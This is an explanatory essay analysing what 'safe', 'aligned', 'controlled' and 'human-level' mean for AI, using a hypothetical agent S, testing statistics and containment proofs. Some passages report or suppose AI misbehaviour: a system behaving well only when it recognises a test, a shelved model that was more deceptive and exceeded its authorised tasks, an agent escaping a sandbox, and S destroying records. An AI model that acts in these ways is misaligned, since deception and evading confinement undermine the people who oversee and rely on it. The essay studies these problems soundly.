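*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the number of uses multiplied by the probability of failure. If customers use S a million times a month, the tests are compatible with anywhere from zero to 1,000 harmful failures a month.

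| Tests without a failure | 95 percent upper bound | Failures a month in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | Up to 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | Up to 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 percent | Up to 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | Up to 1 |

Real evaluations are often smaller than the one imagined for S. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so even a perfect result leaves an upper bound of 0.14 percent on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73 percent chance of completing a set of 313 prompts without a failure. Laboratories could publish the upper bound along with the clean result at no cost, and the paper recommends that they do.

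The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The tests contain the same mix of tasks as real use. If customers often ask S to merge two archives and no test includes this, the bound doesn't apply to merging.
- The tests are independent. If the 3,000 tests are really 30 tasks, each reworded 100 times, and S always responds to a rewording as it did to the original, there are only 30 tests. The upper bound is then 9.5 percent, or 95,000 failures a month.
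- The examiner notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly a trial looked for harm and for how long. A record that S deletes in March may not be missed until the tax return is due.
- The company reports every round of testing. If S fails once in 1,000 uses and the company keeps repeating the 3,000 tests until a round is clean, it has a 64 percent chance of succeeding within 20 rounds.
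- S doesn't change after the tests. A new version needs new tests, unless its maker can show that the change makes no difference.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* found that the comparison between models changed when the definition of failure also included answers that were gibberish or merely failed to refuse.

Directly testing the whole system for very rare disasters is impractical, but it may be possible to test the steps that lead to one. Suppose S can cause a disaster only by finding a password, using it, and then switching off the backups. If the chance of each step, given the previous ones, is below 1 percent, the chance of all three is below one in a million. About 410 clean tests at each step, or 1,230 in total, would establish this with 95 percent confidence overall. Testing the whole sequence would take 3 million. *Clean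 Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) develops a method of this kind for AI agents that act in several steps. The method requires examiners to start S realistically in the middle of a disaster, for instance with a password it has just found, and to know every route by which the disaster could happen.

### When a system behaves differently in tests

All these calculations assume that S fails as often in use as in tests. Suppose S never fails when it recognises a test, but fails 2 percent of the time in unrecognised tests and in real use. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, its failure rate in testing is 0.01 × 2 percent, or 0.02 percent. It then has a 55 percent chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, but would still fail 20,000 times a month in real use.

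If S recognises a fraction *d* of the tests, the bound on its failure rate in use is the bound from testing divided by 1 − *d*. With *d* at 99 percent, the 0.1 percent bound becomes 10 percent. If S recognises every test, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in use, however many the company runs.

This can happen without S having a secret plan, because training may have taught it to be careful when a situation looks like a test, for example because the files have made-up names. Examiners can reduce the problem by building tests from real customers' requests, or by monitoring S in ordinary use and counting its failures. But a system could also behave well under observation and badly in the 98 percent of actions that nobody reviews beforehand.

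### Tolerable risk where extinction is possible

Yampolskiy thinks that people can at best hope for "safer AI", and that this is not enough because safety can't be partial when humanity's survival is at stake. ISO/IEC's guide starts from the opposite position, that all products carry some residual risk and the task is to make it tolerable.

Reducing the risk of extinction is worthwhile even if the risk doesn't fall to zero. Cutting a 10 percent chance of extinction to 1 percent would save 720 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average. If Yampolskiy's claim about partial safety means that such a reduction is worthless, it is wrong. A standard that classes both risks only as "unsafe" also gives no reason to prefer the lower one.

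It could also mean that no remaining risk of extinction is tolerable, which is much more plausible and fits better with the call for sufficient safety. One reason is that risks accumulate. A 0.1 percent annual chance of extinction compounds to 9.5 percent over a century and 63 percent over a thousand years. A civilisation that accepts any fixed annual risk will almost certainly go extinct eventually, so the risk has to keep falling.

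Strictly applied, the engineers' standard of tolerable risk rules out almost everything that Yampolskiy's standard rules out, at least until someone takes the benefits into account. Suppose society tolerates a one in a million annual chance of an industrial accident that kills 1,000 people. If it tolerates the same expected number of deaths from AI, the chance of an event that kills 8 billion people can be no higher than 1 in 8 trillion a year, and nobody could demonstrate so low a figure by testing.

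The two approaches differ on whether benefits can justify risk. Someone who expects advanced AI to cure most diseases may accept a larger risk in exchange. The guide's definition allows this because what is tolerable depends partly on cost-effectiveness and other demands, but Yampolskiy's standard of complete safety does not. If no advanced system can ever be completely safe, as Yampolskiy believes, his standard amounts to a ban. There may be good reasons for a ban, but its supporters should argue for it openly and not build it into the word "safe".

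Some features of engineering practice don't carry over to extinction. The guide describes a cycle in which designers assess a risk, reduce it and assess it again. They can learn from accidents along the way, but no one could do this after extinction. The guide also appeals to the values of society, but extinction would affect everyone, so one company or country can't accept the risk on everyone's behalf. Even for familiar risks, tolerance varies widely. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that society accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year from motor vehicles but only tens from commercial aircraft, though people also drive far more than they fly.

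When a track record is impossible, a developer can present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular context. Fearnley and Habli trace the method to the British nuclear industry of more than sixty years ago. The developer has to state its assumptions, which critics can then challenge one by one. A safety case still needs a threshold for "acceptably", and some writers set it very low. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, an essay on a forum about doing good effectively, calls an AGI safe if deploying it has at most a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That threshold makes sense among people who think disaster is otherwise nearly certain, but calling such a system "safe" would badly mislead anyone else.

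### Alignment, control, security and reliability

Companies often present evidence of other good properties as evidence of safety. The hypothetical cases below show that none of these properties is necessary or sufficient for a system to be safe.

| Property | What it requires | Has it but is unsafe | Lacks it but is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system aims at what the relevant people want | A medical assistant wants just what the doctor wants, but miscalculates a dose | An opponent in a computer game tries to win when its designers wanted it to entertain, and can do nothing outside the game |
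| Control | People can direct, correct and stop the system | A drone obeys every command, and its pilot flies it into a crowd | A toy robot ignores its remote control but is too weak to hurt anyone |
| Security | The system withstands deliberate attack | Nobody can break into a boiler's controller, but its own program sets the pressure too high | Anyone can alter a public display of yesterday's football scores |
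| Reliability | The system consistently does what its specification requires | An archive deletes every file after 30 days, as specified, including files that a hospital still needs | A translation program often declines to translate, and tells the user so |

The translation program is an example of what Varshney and Alemzadeh call safe fail, like an electrical fuse that cuts the power when something goes wrong. Making a system refuse whenever it is unsure makes it less reliable but can make it safer.

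A system's safety can change even if its aims don't. A computer opponent in a game is safe because it has no way to act outside the game. If its owner connected it to a bank account and told it to win at poker, it might no longer be safe. An argument that a misaligned system is safe therefore has to specify what confines the system and for how long.

Security and safety overlap more than the table shows. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a bank's AI system that any fraudster can manipulate is unsafe, because fraud is foreseeable and damages property. Security is therefore part of safety whenever an attack could do intolerable harm.

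### "Broadly safe" in Claude's constitution

The AI company Anthropic uses "safe" in a narrower sense. Its constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants Claude to have, including being "broadly safe". This means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. A broadly safe model doesn't deceive the people responsible for it, sabotage their work or try to stop them from correcting it or shutting it down. It may still refuse a task it considers wrong and say why.

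Causing no harm is a separate matter, which the constitution treats mainly under ethics. Claude could harm a patient by giving wrong advice after an honest mistake and still be broadly safe. It would violate broad safety if it secretly disabled a monitoring program, even if doing so prevented a crime. Anthropic wants Claude to put broad safety ahead of preventing harm when the two conflict. Its reason is that training is imperfect and may give a model bad values without anyone noticing, including the model, and people can correct such a mistake only if the model lets them.

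S could be "broadly safe" in Anthropic's sense, since its file shows that it halted in all 200 drills and nothing in it suggests that S resisted or deceived anyone. But S also destroyed three customers' records. If its maker advertised it as "broadly safe", customers would probably think S was mostly harmless. "Supports human oversight" would be a clearer label.

### Two institutions

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Fearnley and Habli report that, under the old name, the institute's list of "safety-relevant properties" included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy. When the government announced the new name, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as AI helping people with weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom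 of speech.

Whether this reduced the institute's safety work depends on the definition of safety. It did under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's conception, since bias is a harm from AI, but under the catastrophic conception the institute only dropped work that had never belonged to AI safety. The new name is narrower than the institute's work. Security usually means protection against attackers, but the institute's November 2026 warning to the prime minister was about models that don't do what their developers intend, which is a problem even if nobody attacks them.

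OpenAI treated alignment as a condition of safety in its decision about a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28, 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

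Poor alignment doesn't by itself make a system unsafe, as the game's opponent shows, but there is good reason to treat deception as a safety problem in a model for general use. A deceptive model may behave differently in tests, in which case a clean result is weak evidence that it is safe in other ways. Passing the alignment tests would not have made OpenAI's model safe, because it could still have made harmful mistakes or helped a criminal. OpenAI also set the standard itself. ISO/IEC's definition refers to the risk that society tolerates, and a company's threshold may be stricter or looser than that. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

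## Checking arguments that combine the terms

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it inferred from poor alignment that the model was not safe enough to release. Many arguments about AI risk combine the terms in this way. They can go wrong even if every term has a good definition, because a word can change its meaning between one premise and the next. Philosophers call this equivocation, and four steps will usually expose it:

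1. Write the argument as numbered premises and a conclusion, including any premise that its author left unstated.
2. Replace each disputed term with its definition.
3. Check that each definition stays the same throughout.
4. Ask whether each premise is still believable.

If a term's definition changes partway through an argument, the conclusion doesn't follow. Using one definition throughout fixes the logic, but often makes a premise hard to believe. It is only fair to try several definitions before rejecting an argument, since a badly chosen definition can make almost any argument look foolish. A conclusion can still be true if the argument for it fails.

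### Supervising a human-level system

Suppose S's maker reassures a nervous customer with this argument:

1. People can supervise human-level workers.
2. S is human-level.
3. Therefore, people can supervise S.

The first premise is believable because companies have long experience of supervising office workers. But supervision depends on workers resembling their managers in certain ways. They work at roughly the same speed, go home at night, fear dismissal, and mostly make mistakes that another person would recognise. If "human-level" means resembling a human worker in these respects, people can supervise human-level workers, but S isn't one. If it means matching the median office worker on at least 75 of 100 tasks, S is human-level, but the first premise then covers every system with that output, however fast it works and however many copies are running, and experience with people doesn't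 support such a broad claim.

S takes 10,000 actions a day, and one reviewer can check 200. Suppose that an office worker takes 100 actions in an eight-hour day, and that S and the worker each have a 1 percent chance of misunderstanding a new instruction. (These figures are illustrations too.)

| | 1,000 office workers | 1,000 copies of S |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Reviewers needed to check every action | 500 | 50,000 |
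| Actions in the ten minutes before someone steps in | About 2,000 | About 70,000 |
| Result of a confusing instruction | About 10 workers get it wrong | A 1 percent chance that every copy gets it wrong |

The average number of misunderstandings is the same in both columns. But when 10 workers get an instruction wrong, the other 990 may notice, and identical copies of S can't correct one another this way. Copying does help the supervisor in one way, because a reviewer who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them.

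The cost of running S limits the number of copies for now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a system for every copy they can run today, which is more than one for each person on Earth. The trend may well slow before then, but fully reviewing the work of one copy of S already takes 50 people. Because S is well ahead of the median professional in mathematics, some of those reviewers might not be able to tell whether its work was right.

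None of this shows that people can't supervise S. The company could slow it down, or have a person review only the actions that can do lasting damage. If 1 percent of S's actions delete something, each copy makes 100 deletions a day, and one reviewer can check them all. The company can defend this argument with evidence because it depends on how S works, not on S's resemblance to an office worker.

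### Is superintelligence uncontrollable by definition?

The claim that nobody can control a superintelligence is true by definition if "superintelligence" means AI that humans can't control. A definition of "control" can also contain the conclusion, for example if controlling a system means knowing in advance everything it will do. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program could play as well as the program, so by this definition nobody controls a program that beats everyone, even though people can switch it off.

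The claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled is substantive only if the definitions don't already make it true or false. Suppose superintelligence means AI that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything, and control means the ability to direct, correct and stop it. The claim is then that nobody will ever be able to direct, correct or stop such a system. That could be false, so it needs an argument.

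"Cannot" also needs a definition. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people use "impossible" both when something has been proved impossible from stated axioms and when they mean "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky adds that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Researchers' failure so far to find a method of control is evidence that control is difficult, but only a proof could show that it is impossible.

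### The computability argument

The proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run for ever. If there were such a procedure, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on itself and then does the opposite of the answer, which would make the answer wrong.

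Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it can be expected to harm people and lets it act otherwise. Their proof goes like this:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program with any input and always works out correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
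4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T halts. It therefore harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs for ever.
5. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also tells us whether T halts.
6. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, Harm cannot exist.

For example, T could check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, and the harmful step could delete a customer's records. To classify this program correctly, Harm would have to determine whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742. A perfect test for harm would have to resolve every mathematical question that someone can build into a program in this way.

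The proof is sound, but the key terms change meaning between the title and the theorem. The abstract describes superintelligence as intelligence far beyond that of the most gifted humans. In the proof, a superintelligent machine is one that takes input from the world, acts on the world, and can run any program. Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop connected to a printer fits that description. If the proof showed that nobody can control a superintelligence, it would show the same for the laptop.

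"Contained" is also stricter than it sounds, because the strategy must allow every harmless action. A simple filter that refuses any program with a deletion step would block HaltHarm and protect the records without analyzing T. But it doesn't solve the containment problem as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, because it would also block some harmless programs.

### One test for all programs, or a test for one

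*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes the best-known objection. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

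Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. They point out that Turing's result doesn't make every program unpredictable, and accept that approximate tests for harm are possible, with an error rate as small as we like but never zero. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called "such containment" impossible in a draft with the same title, but in the published abstract they say this only of "total containment".

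Alfonseca and colleagues get from arbitrary programs to one particular superintelligence by assuming that it must be able to run any program on any input, so that predicting what it does would mean predicting what all those programs do. CSER replies that engineers could build a highly capable AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, since the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. People can also carry out any program with pencil and paper, and that doesn't make them unpredictable in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues think that preventing an AI from running arbitrary programs would make it useless against problems like epidemics and climate change.

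CSER's argument is stronger, although coding agents now routinely write and run their own programs, which comes fairly close to the assumption. Even for these agents, a time limit removes the halting problem. If S may run a program for at most one hour, a checker can run the same program on the same input for an hour in a sealed environment and see what it does. The checker still won't know how customers will react to the result, but that is because people are hard to predict, which is unrelated to Turing's theorem.

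The error rate is more worrying than Alfonseca and colleagues suggest. A test that misjudges one in a million randomly chosen programs might misjudge most of the programs chosen by a system trying to get past it. Anyone who quotes an error rate for such a test should therefore say how the programs were chosen.

### Later replies

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that Rice's theorem rules out a general test for containment only under some definitions of "contained". Under the theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no general procedure can decide whether a program has a property that depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs, unless all programs have the property or none do. Containment is such a property if it means never giving a harmful output. But Fox thinks a contained machine must also not leak dangerous information while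 it works. Two programs can give identical outputs while one briefly writes a secret into its memory, where an observer could read it. Containment then depends on more than outputs, so Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a general test for it exists.

Here the definition decides whether a theorem applies, but it may not change the answer. The HaltHarm proof doesn't use Rice's theorem, and it seems to work for Fox's definition as well, provided that running T leaks nothing. Fox also suspects that no general test exists, and cites experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI in a text chat and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release it three times out of five. Those experiments show that gatekeepers can be persuaded, but they don't test whether an algorithm can decide containment.

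*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more constructive reply. It agrees that no test works for arbitrary AI systems, and concludes that engineers should build systems from parts with proven properties, in a way that guarantees the system halts. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so in principle someone could check its output for every possible input. This is impossible in practice, because an input of 40 characters takes 320 bits, so there are about 10^96 possible inputs, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

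Melo and colleagues therefore also propose a second program, the judge, that checks each output as it appears and replaces it with a harmless default if it breaks a rule. The combined system never breaks the rule, whatever the network does. The difficulty is writing the rule. For S, a judge could enforce "never delete a record that has no backup", but nobody knows how to program "never harm anyone".

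In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that checking one fixed, finite system is possible in principle but argues that this isn't enough. The check can take too much computation, as in chess, where the number of positions is finite but too large to search. If the system can rewrite itself, no general procedure can determine in advance whether a safe version will have a safe successor. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that handing the job to a second AI doesn't help, because an AI able to audit a general system would itself be general and would need its own auditor, and so on without end.

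These results are also about procedures that have to work in every case, and Gumbau Mezquita says they don't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe. A developer could allow only a short list of changes, or require the AI to supply a proof that each change is safe. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can do it, and there is no need for an endless series of auditors. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a short list limits how far the AI can improve itself, and that requiring proofs rules out safe changes whose proofs are too long.

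The paper's main conclusion, that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety, depends partly on an unusual definition of "narrow". Gumbau Mezquita calls a system narrow once its behaviour has stopped changing. A fixed version of S that did every cognitive task as well as the best expert would therefore be narrow, although it would be an AGI by the usual definitions. The conclusion does not follow if "general" has its usual meaning.

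Another shift is from "unpredictable" to "uncontrollable". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Turing's result and Gödel's theorem on the limits of proof to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if that is right, control doesn't always require prediction. A thermostat can't predict the weather, but it keeps a room at 20 degrees by responding to changes in temperature. Control of this kind fails if a system can do irreversible damage before anyone responds, so the system's speed matters more here than the limits of computation.

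The substantive case for uncontrollability therefore has to come from elsewhere. It might run as follows:

1. A superintelligence would be better than any human organisation at evading supervision.
2. It would have some aim that supervision obstructs.
3. It would have the access it needs to act on that aim.
4. Therefore, nobody could stop it.

Computability theory supports none of these premises, but ordinary evidence can bear on them. For example, an AI agent at OpenAI got out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to confine it, and Constantin reports that the company then suspended work on its strongest models in September. The escape is some evidence that developers can't assume confinement will work, but it is weak evidence about whether better confinement would fail too. The second premise is false of a perfectly aligned system, which is why many people hope that alignment will keep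 humans in control.

### Does alignment keep people in control?

That hope also depends on an argument:

1. The AI is aligned.
2. An aligned AI does what people want.
3. People who get what they want from an AI are in control of it.
4. Therefore, people remain in control.

OpenAI now rejects the inference that aligned AI would remain under human control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* also lists human control and alignment with human intent as separate requirements. But in an earlier account of its safety philosophy, the company had described people staying in control because AIs do what people direct them to do. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's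 Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, disputed this and did not see how AI could remain a "mere tool".

Brcic and Yampolskiy use a definition that favours the inference. They define control over a system as the ability to influence it so that one gets the outcomes one wants. This includes what Yampolskiy calls aligned control, so control through an aligned agent is sufficient.

If control means that the AI does what people want, the third premise is close to true by definition, and the conclusion means little more than that people get what they want. If control means being able to direct, correct and stop the AI, the third premise is false. Suppose a loyal regent governs for a nine-year-old king and does everything the king would want if he were older. The king gets what he wants but can't overrule the regent, so he is not in control in this second sense.

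The second premise is also weaker than it looks. An AI can aim at what people want and fail to achieve it. Those people may be only its owners, and then everyone else may have no influence over it. Brcic and Yampolskiy define alignment differently, as a situation in which every party does at least as well by cooperating as by acting selfishly. A supermarket and its customers may well be aligned in that sense, though neither controls the other.

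We can repair the argument by adding the premise that people want to keep the ability to correct the AI. An AI aligned with this wish would explain its plans, accept corrections and stop when told to. Alignment would then support control, at least until the wish for control conflicted with other wishes. Suppose the AI finds a cure for a fatal disease, but experts would need ten years to understand why it works. If people approve the cure at once, they rely on a judgement they can't check. If they wait, they keep control in a fuller sense, but patients die. Even a perfectly aligned AI can't remove this choice, because people want both control and an immediate cure.

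OpenAI's warning is plausible if control requires understanding. Someone who thinks control through an aligned agent is enough could reply that the people who approved the cure did so freely and could have refused. So far, the two sides mostly disagree about what "control" means.

People may also disagree about how anyone would know that an AI was aligned, and agreeing on definitions would not settle that question. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an AI is secretly misaligned, and that a separate off-switch would stop a misaligned AI nine times out of ten. The chance of a misaligned AI that nobody can stop is then 0.5 percent. If people rely on alignment as their only means of control, the chance is 5 percent, because a failure of alignment is also a failure of control. Anyone who argues that an AI is under control because it is aligned should therefore say what people could still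 do if it turned out to be misaligned.

### The company's claim, rewritten

The company that makes S says that S is human-level, under the company's control and safe to deploy. Each of these terms has lenient and strict definitions, and the company's figures are already enough to show whether S meets most of them. The table uses one lenient and one strict definition of each term.

| Term | Lenient definition | Result | Strict definition | Result |
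|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level | Does at least 75 of 100 office tasks as well as the median office worker | Met, with 80 | Does at least 75 of them as well as the best available specialist | Not met, with 30 |
| Under control | Staff can halt S in the middle of a task | Met in all 200 drills | Staff can also undo what S has done | Not met, since three customers' records are gone |
| Safe | S injures nobody | Met in the six-month trial | S permanently destroys the records of at most 1 customer in 1,000 | Not met, with 3 |

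With two definitions for each of three terms, the claim has eight possible readings, and it is true on only one of them.

Because the claim combines the terms, a single version of S also has to meet all three definitions under the same conditions. If a person had to approve every action in advance, the company would have much better control, but S would complete only 200 actions a day. A company could truthfully describe the ability of the unrestricted system and the safety of the restricted one, even though neither system had both properties.

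A version that an outsider could check might read:

- *Ability.* Version 1 of S did 80 of 100 listed office tasks at least as well as the median office worker without AI assistance. It costs 400 dollars for an hour's worth of work.
- *Control.* Staff halted version 1 in all 200 drills. With 95 percent confidence, halting works at least 98.5 percent of the time in similar conditions. A person reviews 2 percent of S's actions before they take effect, and staff cannot restore deleted records.
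- *Harm.* In a six-month trial with 1,000 customers, version 1 injured nobody and permanently destroyed the records of three customers.
- *Repair.* Version 2 corrects the fault that caused those losses and had no harmful failures in 3,000 independent tests. With 95 percent confidence, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses like those in the tests.
- *Use.* The company offers S for office work in which the customer keeps a separate copy of every record.

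This is much longer than the original claim, but it reveals a gap that was hidden in the short version. The company wants to sell version 2, and the task results, drills and trial all come from version 1. Before relying on them, the company would have to repeat them on version 2 or show that the repair doesn't affect the results.
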